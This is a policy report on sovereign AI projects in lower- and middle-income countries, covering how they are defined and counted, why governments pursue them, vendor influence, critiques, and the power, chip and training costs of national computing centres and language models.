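# Sovereign AI in Lower-Income Countries and International Safety Coordination

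## What sovereign AI means and how many countries are pursuing it

Sovereign AI is government-backed AI computing, models or data meant to give a country more control over the technology and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Examples include a supercomputer at a public university, a language model adapted to the national language with state money, and a public archive of text for training such models. These projects respond to a market dominated by the United States and China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that the two countries hold 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI. Their companies have also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

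By mid-2026 the Center for a New American Security had found sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, a growing number of them outside the rich world. These countries' governments also have a stake in international work on AI safety, in which states test models together, report accidents to each other and agree on technical standards. Whether the projects help or hinder that work depends partly on what they are, and governments use the term "sovereign AI" for very different things.

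### Technical terms

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that shape its output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Parameter counts give a rough idea of how far government-trained models are from the frontier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. About two-thirds of the models that governments elsewhere have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), and all of them lag far behind the frontier in ability.

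A ministry can use a strong model without owning one by buying access through an application programming interface (API). Its software sends requests over the internet to a model on the owner's computers. The owner keeps the parameters and can end the service. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and change it. Well-known open-weight families include Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from China's Alibaba.

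Many national projects start with an existing open-weight model, called the base model, and fine-tune it. This means training it further on additional data, often text in a local language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the purpose of fine-tuning as adapting a model to a specific task or making it more useful in general. Fine-tuning costs a fraction of what training from scratch does, but it means building on someone else's model, in most cases an American one.

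### Competing definitions

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide the concept into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. The two work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity. Under norms they place the embedding of local languages, values and cultural priorities in AI systems. They regard sovereignty as a matter of degree, and they express the degree as a weighted sum,

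S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N,

in which D, C, M and N are a country's capacities in the four pillars, each between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Money buys capacity with diminishing returns. Spending x on data, for example, yields D = 1 − e^(−ax), where a higher value of a means that the country's institutions and suppliers turn each dollar into more capacity. Control over models also gets a bonus, θDC, which multiplies data by compute and therefore vanishes if either is missing. A computing centre without usable national data, in other words, does much less for a country's control over models than the same centre with it.

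The remaining choice in their model is openness, O, which runs from 0 (isolation) to 1 (a highly networked country). Foreign partnerships and shared models bring benefits that taper off, g·ln(1 + kO), and an exposure to outside pressure that grows steadily, pO. A government that gives sovereignty the weight α, and has a sensitivity to risk of λ, does best where the next bit of openness brings as much as it costs:

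O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k,

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Isolation is the best policy only if the very first step towards cooperation costs more than it brings. Singh and Sengupta conclude that countries need "managed interdependence". The formula is no use for ranking countries, however. Its weights stand for a government's priorities, so two countries with identical chips, data and models can have different scores.

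The fourth pillar, norms, is the least settled. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a study of the water and energy that sovereign AI consumes in the Global South, uses the same four pillars but interprets norms as regulatory standards, safety protocols and ethical guidelines. Under that interpretation, a country becomes more sovereign when it sets up an office to test AI models, even if it owns no models.

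Governments disagree about what sovereign AI means at least as much as scholars do. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, separates a "harder" notion, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over what it imports. Most countries can't achieve the harder version, and the softer one may give them a false sense of security because vendors still hold more power in the relationship. The institute's examples include Chile and Taiwan, which invest in domestic open models for cultural autonomy, and France and Brazil, which strengthen regulatory oversight in pursuit of the same goal.

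*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) compares two policies that are nearly opposite. The European Union proposes to restrict foreign cloud providers in sensitive work, while Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can always switch between them. The American government has its own version of sovereignty. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told governments that they could have sovereign infrastructure, data, models and policies now by adopting American technology while their own companies caught up. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* summarises this offer as a purchase in which American companies build the system and the buyer owns it.

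*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop of the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford, proposes "AI agency" as the better term, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its national interests. That probably describes what most governments want, but it is hard to use for counting the countries pursuing sovereign AI, because a count needs a test that a given project either passes or fails.

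### How CNAS decides what counts

The *Sovereign AI Index* (CNAS, 2026), a database of projects outside the United States and China, counts a project as sovereign AI if it meets three criteria. The project must have material government support, meaning both a document (a law, a contract, a grant agreement) and an actual contribution such as money, land or computing time. It must explicitly aim to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, whether for security, the economy or culture. It must also involve a substantive investment in infrastructure, models or data.

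A project with a public budget counts as "substantive" if the government contributes at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS set these floors low to avoid mistaking a poor country's small budget for a lack of ambition. If the budget is secret, CNAS judges the project by its hardware, the size of its model or the reach of its service, and also looks for documentation of how public money or resources reach it. Computing projects must have their machines in the country or, for shared programmes, in the region. Foreign vendors may take part as long as a ministry, state company or similar body funds the project or is a party to the contract.

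CNAS's test includes three of the four pillars. It omits norms, because CNAS excludes regulation and governance frameworks that come without investment in technology, so a Brazilian or French regulator does not add to its country's count. CNAS also excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI services through an API. A government that can afford only such a contract does not appear in the index, which may well miss some of the poorest countries' activity as a result.

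### Which countries are the smaller states

This report uses "smaller states" to mean low- and middle-income countries that do not develop frontier models, whatever their population. Pakistan and Papua New Guinea both qualify, but Singapore is too rich. The report follows the World Bank's income classification, which for the year to June 2026 puts the upper limit for middle-income countries at $13,935 in national income per person. China is also below that limit, but it does not qualify because its companies develop frontier models.

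India and Brazil are also middle-income countries, but they serve as comparison cases because they have resources that most of the others lack. India hosts 11 projects, more than any other country in the index, and is among the few places with working programmes in all three of compute, models and data. Chavez, who co-wrote the index, lists India in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) with Japan, Germany and South Korea as countries that train models from scratch and aim for the frontier. Brazil invests broadly across the uses of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while Chile and Argentina concentrate on particular fields.

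India and Brazil also have something to bargain with. The Carnegie and Stanford memo identifies India's data and Brazil's energy as assets that the United States wants, but says it is unclear how much leverage states without such assets have. Ghana and Nepal, for example, may not be able to get the same deal as India.

### The count in mid-2026

CNAS dates the first project in its index to January 2023. By the end of that year, 16 governments had launched at least one, most of them in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. The first edition of the index, with data to January 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. The August 2026 edition, with data to June, lists 184 in 67 countries. Governments launched 41 of these in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 launched in the second half of 2025.

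Ten countries entered the index for the first time in the first half of 2026. Five are in Asia and the Pacific (Nepal, Pakistan, Cambodia, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea), three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic) and two in Africa (Ghana and Egypt). CNAS describes all ten as lower- and middle-income economies, but the World Bank lists Uruguay as high-income, and its July 2026 update, *Who moves up and why?*, moved no country down. Of the other nine, six are lower-middle-income and three are upper-middle-income, including the Philippines, which moved up in that update. None is low-income, so sovereign AI has so far spread beyond rich countries mostly to middle-income ones. Uganda, where a project has built on Qwen, is an exception.

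Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of all projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. These shares are approximate. CNAS says it counts a project in every category it touches, which should push the total above 100 percent, yet the three figures add up to exactly 100. Even so, the focus is clearly shifting toward infrastructure, which accounted for 80 percent of new projects in early 2026, while data projects fell to 5 percent. Ghana and South Africa launched the first computing projects that CNAS has recorded in sub-Saharan Africa. If Singh and Sengupta are right that data and compute reinforce each other, many governments are investing in compute but much less in the data that would complement it.

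Most countries have done little so far. About 27 countries in the index, or 40 percent, back a single project, while ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all entries. Spending is far more concentrated. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of all disclosed investment, with nearly two-thirds coming from the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The index counts projects regardless of size, so a shared computing facility at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million and a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi each count as one.

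### What the index cannot show

CNAS's spending figures combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its source documents do not consistently distinguish them. CNAS warns against treating the totals as money already in use. A government that announces billions for the next decade can look far more active than one that has already paid for a working machine. Secret budgets can also make a country look less active than it is. For example, the index gives no amount for a 519-billion-parameter South Korean model, one of the largest it lists.

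The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the disclosed money in the CNAS index. Yet the AI Index, which excludes planned systems, counted only 3 public or public-private AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa in 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 2 in South Asia. The two sources measure different things, since the AI Index counts machines regardless of size and omits purely private ones. Still, the low Middle Eastern count suggests that a good part of the Gulf's disclosed spending had not yet become public hardware.

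Project counts also have weaknesses. The CNAS index includes a project once a government backs its announcement with a formal agreement, even though the project may be delayed or never happen. CNAS grades the certainty of each entry but does not publish the grades, so outsiders cannot see which entries have weak evidence. It also acknowledges that it can miss projects without documents in English or an easily translated language. Similarly, the AI Index's count of model releases includes none from sub-Saharan Africa, although researchers have built models such as AfriBERTa and EthioLLM for the region's languages.

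The CNAS index records each project's hardware, budget, partners and licence. For assessing safety, its larger gap is that it doesn't record whether anyone tested the model for dangerous behaviour or who would hear about a failure.

### Three parts of safety coordination

That omission is consistent with the wider debate. The Carnegie and Stanford memo finds that arguments about sovereignty in emerging economies focus on dependence and market power, and that large cross-border risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, have not been central. Governments that want to work together on such risks have three practical tools.

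Shared evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, meant to help institutes in different countries trust and build on each other's results. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, of which only Kenya is a smaller state.

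When an AI system causes or nearly causes harm in one country, incident reporting can warn other countries. Common standards give developers, testers and regulators the same terms and procedures, so that one country can accept safety checks carried out in another.

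## Why lower-income governments want their own AI

A government's reasons for wanting its own AI shape what it builds, and therefore what other countries may later want to test or need to be warned about. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, begins its analysis of sovereign AI by identifying a state's motives, which it sorts into three groups. National interest covers security and prosperity, including the protection of local industry and jobs. Technological sovereignty means control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology. Soft power is influence through culture and the standards a country promotes.

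The second step is to identify which layers of technology the state tries to control: hardware (chips, data centres, networks and energy), software (models and data) or the applications that people use. A state can be fairly independent in one layer and wholly dependent in another. India, for example, has all three motives and builds its own language models, but runs them largely on American chips and clouds.

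CSET's other cases are the United States, China, France and Singapore, all richer than India. For lower-income countries without India's resources, the best evidence of motive is usually what their governments have signed, funded or passed into law.

### Language and culture

Foreign models work badly in many national languages, mainly because developers have little text or speech in those languages to train on. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a study of AI in developing countries, finds that most African languages have fewer than 10 hours of clearly licensed, usable audio. It also finds that AI answers questions about public services better in English-speaking countries, even after adjusting for income.

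*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nigeria's government responded by working with a local company, Awarri, on N-ATLAS, an open-source model for African languages. Malawi started with data. Its research and education network and the World Bank set up a National Language Data Trust, which signed 15 licensing agreements with media houses and government agencies. The agreements raised the supply of good audio in Chichewa, a national language, from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour. At that price, 10,000 hours cost less than $100,000, which could put the scheme below CNAS's threshold for datasets.

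Governments that want AI in their own languages need recordings, texts and fine-tuning, none of which requires a new data centre. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, said it had trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000.

Cultural reasons for building a national model are harder to separate from political ones. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of South Korea, where efforts to build national models followed an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 that ownership of the Dokdo islands was in dispute with Japan. The South Korean government denies that a dispute exists. A national model can serve a language that a foreign developer has neglected, but it also lets a government supply its own answer to a contested question.

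### Access and security

Gordon writes that smaller economies want sovereignty mostly because they fear a foreign supplier will cut them off. The loss of access to US models in June 2026 showed that this can happen. African Union members included sovereign computing infrastructure in their 2025 declaration on AI. A government that fears losing access needs a model it can run without the owner's consent, in practice an open-weight one, and machines to run it on. Unlike the language motive, the access motive is therefore also a reason to want hardware.

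However, countries also depend on foreign suppliers for hardware. Kazakhstan waited a long time for the Nvidia chips in its first supercomputer because of American export controls, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A country that has already installed its chips and downloaded its model can at least keep using them.

Governments also want AI for defence, policing and vital records that foreigners can neither read nor switch off. Control over data is a motive in its own right. An air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the supplier's global network, is the type of project that fits this aim most closely. The company DNeX operates such systems in Malaysia.

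Hosting a system at home does not necessarily make it safer. The World Bank warns that local hosting can be less secure if a government can't maintain the system, watch for intrusions or run a backup. In 2022 Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on storing government data in the cloud, and more than 100 state registries moved to international providers, so services continued while the war destroyed infrastructure at home. For Ukraine, Russian missiles were a greater danger to those records than a foreign cloud company. A government that mainly fears sanctions or foreign spying could reasonably choose local hosting.

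### Jobs, foreign currency and standing

Many governments hope that AI infrastructure will bring investment and jobs. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity to attract data centres, and India has promised foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank accepts that local data centres can create jobs and help local AI companies grow, but only where there are skilled workers, start-ups and affordable power. It also warns that governments may compete by making ever more generous offers and leave taxpayers with most of the risk.

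Governments can support companies instead of buildings. Tunisia's Startup Act gives eligible firms tax relief and simpler customs procedures. These firms were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than firms that did not qualify, but they added only slightly more workers (an average of 2, compared with 1.8).

The Tunisian law also makes it easier for start-ups to obtain foreign currency. Difficulty getting it is a practical obstacle to using AI in many poorer countries, because foreign providers charge for API access and some firms can't get the currency or credit card they need to pay. Small companies can't get around this the way large ones often do.

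A domestic service that charges in local currency would spare its customers from paying in foreign currency, but its operator would still have to import the chips and cover running costs. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia's licence for using its AI software in production starts at $4,500 per chip per year, so a centre with 1,000 chips would owe about $4.5 million annually if it relied on that software. A national centre saves foreign currency only if equipping and running it takes less foreign currency than its users would have spent on the foreign services it replaces.

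Some governments want their own AI for national standing, the motive closest to what CSET calls soft power. This can lead them to build a prestigious supercomputer or a model with a national name, but smaller states can also seek influence together. Rwanda, a low-income country, worked with Singapore on the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which they presented at a United Nations summit in September 2024 on behalf of a forum of 108 countries. In Yew and colleagues' interpretation, the playbook redefines sovereignty as something small states gain by pooling talent and buying power. National standing fits more easily with international coordination than the other motives do.

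### Did vendors create the demand?

Companies that sell AI have good reason to encourage all of these motives. In November 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He made similar remarks at a summit of governments in Dubai, and Nvidia launched its sovereign AI initiatives in February 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues call the company a primary driver and beneficiary of the term. By June 2026 they had found ready-made AI data centres from Nvidia, which it calls "AI factories", in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

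Nvidia also needs new customers, because the American cloud companies that buy many of its chips are now designing their own. National telecoms operators are an obvious alternative and are often its partners in these projects. Other vendors have followed. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way by June 2026, and CSET notes that Chinese firms such as Zhipu AI offer foreign governments "sovereign" systems that run on local machines but still depend on Chinese technology.

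Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such offers usually shift a country's dependence rather than end it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's products, for instance, would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to a rival. They work at or with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Their criticism is more credible because it goes against those funders' interests. However, the funding is a reason to treat with some caution their more favourable finding that the offers meet real needs and have given many local developers their first access to AI chips.

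Yew and colleagues compare the sale of sovereign AI with the twentieth-century oil business in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, described its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership and promised science and national modernisation, much as Nvidia does today. The Saudi monarchy also used this account of the company's work to support its claims to territory.

Even after governments nationalised their oil, they kept depending on foreign experts, because local staff had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machines while research and engineering stayed abroad. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Yew and colleagues suggest judging such programmes by whether people learn skills they could use with any supplier's equipment, a test that a ministry could write into a contract.

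The paper acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy a resource in the ground, whereas AI companies come to sell something they say any country can develop. The analogy also doesn't show who wanted the projects first.

Governments can reply that their aims are older than the marketing. The United Nations declared in 1962 that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and China set out its idea of internet sovereignty in 2010. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) reports that researchers at FGV Law School in Brazil had begun to apply a framework for AI sovereignty by about 2022. CNAS counted 16 governments that had launched sovereign AI projects before the end of 2023, which was before Nvidia's official programme began.

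That defence works well for richer countries but less well for smaller states. Ghana, Nepal and Pakistan, for example, entered CNAS's index only in 2026, after two years of heavy promotion. Vendors may have persuaded them, but by then they also had better open-weight models to build on and more reason to worry about access.

Vendors probably influenced what governments bought more than whether they wanted their own AI. AI systems work poorly in a national language mainly because they lack data in it, yet most new projects in early 2026 built infrastructure and very few collected data. Nvidia sells data centres as finished packages, but no comparable vendor sells thousands of hours of recorded speech in languages such as Chichewa.

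### The case against national projects

Wayan Vota, a co-founder of the development website ICTworks, thinks most countries should leave model-building to others. In *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, Vota (2025) estimates that perhaps 10 percent of AI uses, such as military ones, need local control. He considers global models superior for the other 90 percent, including medical diagnosis, farming and education, because their developers can spread research costs across the whole world. He therefore thinks countries should concentrate on the application layer and adapt those models to local problems. His example is Intelehealth, a telemedicine service he has worked with, which halved the time to diagnosis by tuning global models to local conditions.

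Vota's percentages are his own guess, and his cost comparison is not quite fair. He compares national AI budgets with the more than $100 billion that four American companies spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in the first half of 2024. That is a strong argument against trying to match the most advanced models, but few smaller states are trying to. Many of them fine-tune an open-weight model, which Vota himself recommends.

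The World Bank makes the case more carefully, calling the pursuit of AI sovereignty a possible "development trap". First, the projects often fail to deliver independence, since a country with its own data centre still needs foreign chips and software. Second, a government that has staked its sovereignty on a data centre can't simply move the project elsewhere when local people object, as a private developer can. Residents are already protesting in Johor, the Malaysian state where Southeast Asia's data-centre boom is concentrated.

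The third problem is scale. AI gets cheaper per user as more people share the same chips, models and research. A country that builds its own system loses some of that saving and shrinks the market for everyone else, which raises costs further, most of all for the smallest countries. The money it spends is also unavailable for health, education or other infrastructure.

Cheap applications can help a great deal without any of this. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. One of the Bank's favourite examples is Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. It produced nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student.

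Imported models still need a lot of adaptation. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. An application can also stop working if the foreign model it relies on becomes unavailable. The World Bank concedes that sovereignty measures are rational for a government that wants to reduce dependence, but it objects mainly that they are an expensive and unreliable way to do so.

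### What actually holds back AI use

As the critics would expect, a lack of national chips and models is mostly not what keeps people in poorer countries from using AI. In the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of the working-age population in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South, according to Microsoft figures in Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. Much of the gap probably comes from more basic shortages that a national supercomputer would not fix. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people had electricity in 2023, and only about a quarter used the internet in 2024. A typical smartphone there costs about 60 percent of a month's income, compared with 4 percent in high-income countries.

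The World Bank also surveyed more than 3,800 formal firms with at least five employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. It asked each firm for its main reason for not using AI, or not using more of it. The most common reasons were lack of knowledge and high cost. The published reasons do not include computing power or language, so a firm that found a chatbot useless in Hausa or Swahili would have had to give a different reason.

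Another survey, of 700 senior executives at medium and large companies in seven emerging markets, including Egypt, Indonesia and Kenya, gives a very different impression. The National's *One in five businesses in emerging markets not ready for AI adoption* (2025) reports that about 84 percent named high-capacity computing as a significant barrier, and almost 81 percent reported limited or no access to training data. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that sells AI infrastructure, produced the survey with Economist Impact, so it had an interest in the result.

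Even so, both surveys may be right. To use AI, a company needs electricity, an internet connection and people who know what the tools can do. To build or adapt AI, it also needs data and computing power. Far fewer companies do this, and larger companies are more likely to.

In government, by contrast, the World Bank found that the most common barrier to AI was poor or missing data. Services that citizens use directly also depended heavily on skills, internet connections and support for local languages, especially in poorer countries. These findings support part of the sovereign AI agenda, since few foreign companies are likely to digitise a country's court rulings or record its smaller languages. They give much less support to building data centres, which may stand idle if a country lacks the skills and electricity to use them.

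The poorest governments are the least able to recover from that mistake. They have heavy debts and little capacity to build infrastructure or train people, according to World Bank economists in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

### Sovereignty as the capacity to choose

Belli, a legal scholar at FGV, agrees with the critics that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries, but he doesn't think those countries should give up on sovereignty. He defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep its self-determination, agency and control over them. A country can have much of this capacity while importing most of its technology.

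His framework has eight layers: data, models, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety frameworks. The list is broader than CNAS's three categories. For example, training engineers also counts towards sovereignty. He wants governments to build this capacity on three pillars: agency, interoperability and openness.

Interoperability means that products from different suppliers work together, so a buyer can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The World Bank recommends much the same approach, but presents interoperability as an alternative to sovereignty rather than part of it. It advises governments to buy from several countries, use open-weight models and negotiate together with like-minded states. It presents the instant-payment networks UPI in India and Pix in Brazil as examples to follow, because each connects many banks and payment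 apps through one shared system.

This seems a better goal for smaller states than owning every layer, and they can judge any project by whether it will make changing supplier easier or harder. A cheap language dataset makes it easier because developers can use the data with many different models. A complete package from one company may make it harder, even if the state owns the machines and keeps them in the capital.

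Having several suppliers to choose from can also create problems. Parts from different countries may not work together, and they can come with conflicting legal obligations. Economic ties also limit a government's freedom to choose, even when nobody threatens it. The World Bank gives the example of the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on genetically modified organisms, which countries with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify early and countries closer to the United States late or not at all. A small economy that depends heavily on exports to one AI power may be free to choose only one supplier, even when several are available.

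A government also has to know which product is better. More than half of the public agencies the World Bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income countries had no system for evaluating how well their AI performed.

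## Building national computing centres and language models, and what they cost

A government that wants its own AI has to find electricity and a site, get chips, choose a model to start from, gather text, train the model and then pay to keep it running. Training can be one of the cheaper steps for the modest models that smaller states build, though it attracts most of the attention. Securing power, financing, staff and enough users is often harder.

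### Power and a site

AI chips need a lot of steady electricity. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 1,024 chips needs 1.31 megawatts for the computers alone, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. Cooling and other overheads add to this. Engineers measure them with power usage effectiveness, the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. This ratio is about 1.2 in a new, very large data centre and 1.8 in an ordinary one in a hot climate, so the cluster needs between 1.57 and 2.35 megawatts from the grid.

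Many city sites cannot easily supply that much power. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 1 megawatt in industrial districts in Querétaro, Mexico, and São Paulo, Brazil. Above that, a project may need stronger transformers, a second supply line or an environmental assessment, and above 10 megawatts it typically needs its own substation.

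Poorer countries have weaker grids than these two districts. In Bangladesh nearly everyone has an electricity connection, but power rationing is common and more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year. The country's draft AI policy calls for central purchasing of AI chips for all government agencies, but doesn't cover where to put them or how the grid would power them.

The cost of running a centre also depends on the price of electricity. Bright Simons, vice-president of the think tank IMANI Africa, told Ghana's technology minister in October 2026 that nobody builds an AI centre unless energy costs roughly 3 cents, presumably per kilowatt-hour (reported by the news site Ghanamma in *Bright Simons questions Sam George on feasibility of Ghana’s AI compute centre*, 2026). At that price, the electricity to run the 1,024-chip cluster at 2.35 megawatts all year would cost about $620,000,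 compared with about $2.3 million at the 11 cents that Malagon and colleagues assume for Brazilian industry.

### Buying or renting chips

Malagon and colleagues price an H100 GPU at $33,000 and the older, slower A100 at $12,000, and add 30 percent for memory, networking and other parts. With those parts included, 1,024 H100s cost about $44 million before import duty.

Chips also lose value quickly. At a workshop in Cape Town in May 2026, Rob Simmonds of the ilifu research cloud said that a cluster depreciates most in its first 18 months. Thwani (2026) reports in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* that Simmonds advised getting a reliable system running as fast as possible, even if it performs less well. A slow tender or a late grid connection can waste much of those 18 months.

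A country that can't keep its own chips busy would do better to rent. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a set of slides by the head of pre-training for that Latin American model, estimates that renting 256 H200 chips for 14 months would cost $13 million, or about $5 per chip-hour. Buying an H100 with its share of other parts costs $42,900, or $1.22 for each hour of a four-year life. If the chip is busy only a quarter of the time, the cost rises to $4.90 per useful hour, not counting electricity, staff or a building.

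In India, cloud companies supply the chips and the state subsidises their use. The national AI programme offers 34,381 chips through 14 providers at 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

### Choosing a starting point and finding text

The amount of text in a language largely determines whether training from scratch is an option. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, mostly researchers at Microsoft, counted the words available in more than 1,000 languages in a large, cleaned collection of web pages. They recommend a different approach for each level of supply:

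- For languages with more than 2 billion words, existing models usually need only light adaptation.
- Languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words need continued training, in which a base model keeps learning from large amounts of new text.
- With fewer than 5 million words, the best approach is to translate each question into English, have an English-language model answer it and translate the answer back.

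Some researchers consider training a language model from scratch infeasible for languages with under 2 billion words of text. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee that much text. Saraiki, spoken by millions of people in Pakistan, has far less presence online than Icelandic, which has fewer speakers.

Their model for Malawi's Chichewa shows how to work with a small supply. They used a large language model to clean and expand the available Chichewa text, then added English educational material that they had machine-translated into Chichewa. They also kept some English text in the mix so that the model wouldn't lose its English. After continued training they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers, and finally merged it with the model they had started from:

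M = G + α(I − G) + β(E − G).

Here G is the original base model, I is the version its developer tuned to follow instructions, and E is the new Chichewa model. The numbers α and β set how much of each change to keep, and the merger needs no further training. The merged model, which has 4 billion parameters, did better in Chichewa than the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. However, much of its training text came from English, so it probably learned more about the Chichewa language than about Malawi.

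Many governments still choose to train models from scratch. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

### What training costs

A simple rule gives the approximate number of calculations in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which a model splits its text. The model needs about two calculations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it needed 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or 1.26 × 10²³ calculations.

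To convert this into chip-hours, divide by the number of calculations a chip performs in an hour:

chip-hours = C / (3,600 × P × u),

where P is the chip's peak speed per second and u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 2,000 trillion calculations per second at low numerical precision, and an H200 has the same. Malagon and colleagues assume that real training reaches 55.2 percent of the peak. On that assumption Latam-GPT needed about 32,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 128 chips. Florez's estimate of six days would require the chips to run at full speed throughout, which real training runs don't manage.

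Even 55 percent looks optimistic, based on a rough check using the CNAS index's data on A.X K1, a South Korean model. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips. If they went through the text once, the chips averaged only 10 to 15 percent of their peak speed. The table therefore gives a range for three training runs, with rent at $5 per chip-hour.

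| Training run | Calculations | Chip-hours at 55% of peak | Chip-hours at 15% of peak | Rent | Florez's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with 300 billion tokens (Latam-GPT) | 1.26 × 10²³ | 32,000 | 117,000 | $0.16–0.58 million | $0.36 million |
| Training a model of that size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | 211,000 | 778,000 | $1.1–3.9 million | $1.2 million |
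| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 827,000 | 3,040,000 | $4.1–15 million | $13 million |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the calculation uses the smaller number.

Training a model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost $1 million to $4 million. Llama 3.1, the base model for Latam-GPT, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about eight times as many, and renting the computing power to match that would cost roughly $8 million to $30 million. A country that adapts an open-weight model gets the benefit of that earlier training for free.

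### The Brazil and Mexico study

Malagon and colleagues asked whether Brazil and Mexico could afford to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. They assumed that training would take 3.0 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than in the table, and that the government would buy its chips instead of renting them. By their formula, training would take about 350 H100s for 90 days or 210 for 150 days. With A100s, it would take about 2,240 for 90 days or 1,340 for 150 days.

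They estimate the cost at $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s. Both ranges are below their affordability limit of $52 million, which they based on first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme. Electricity costs less than $0.4 million. They mainly recommend training for longer, because extending the run from 90 to 150 days cuts the number of chips needed by 40 percent.

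These estimates are probably too low. The published costs for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical, even though Brazil charges a 16 percent import duty and Mexico charges none. For H100s, the formula behind the estimates gives about $9–15 million for Mexico and $10–17 million for Brazil.

The assumed chip speed matters much more. If H100s reached only 15 percent of their peak, the published estimate of $8–14 million would rise to roughly $30–50 million, close to the affordable limit. The study's case for H100s also depends on this assumption. If H100s ran that slowly while A100s still reached 55 percent of their own, much lower peak, the A100s would be cheaper.

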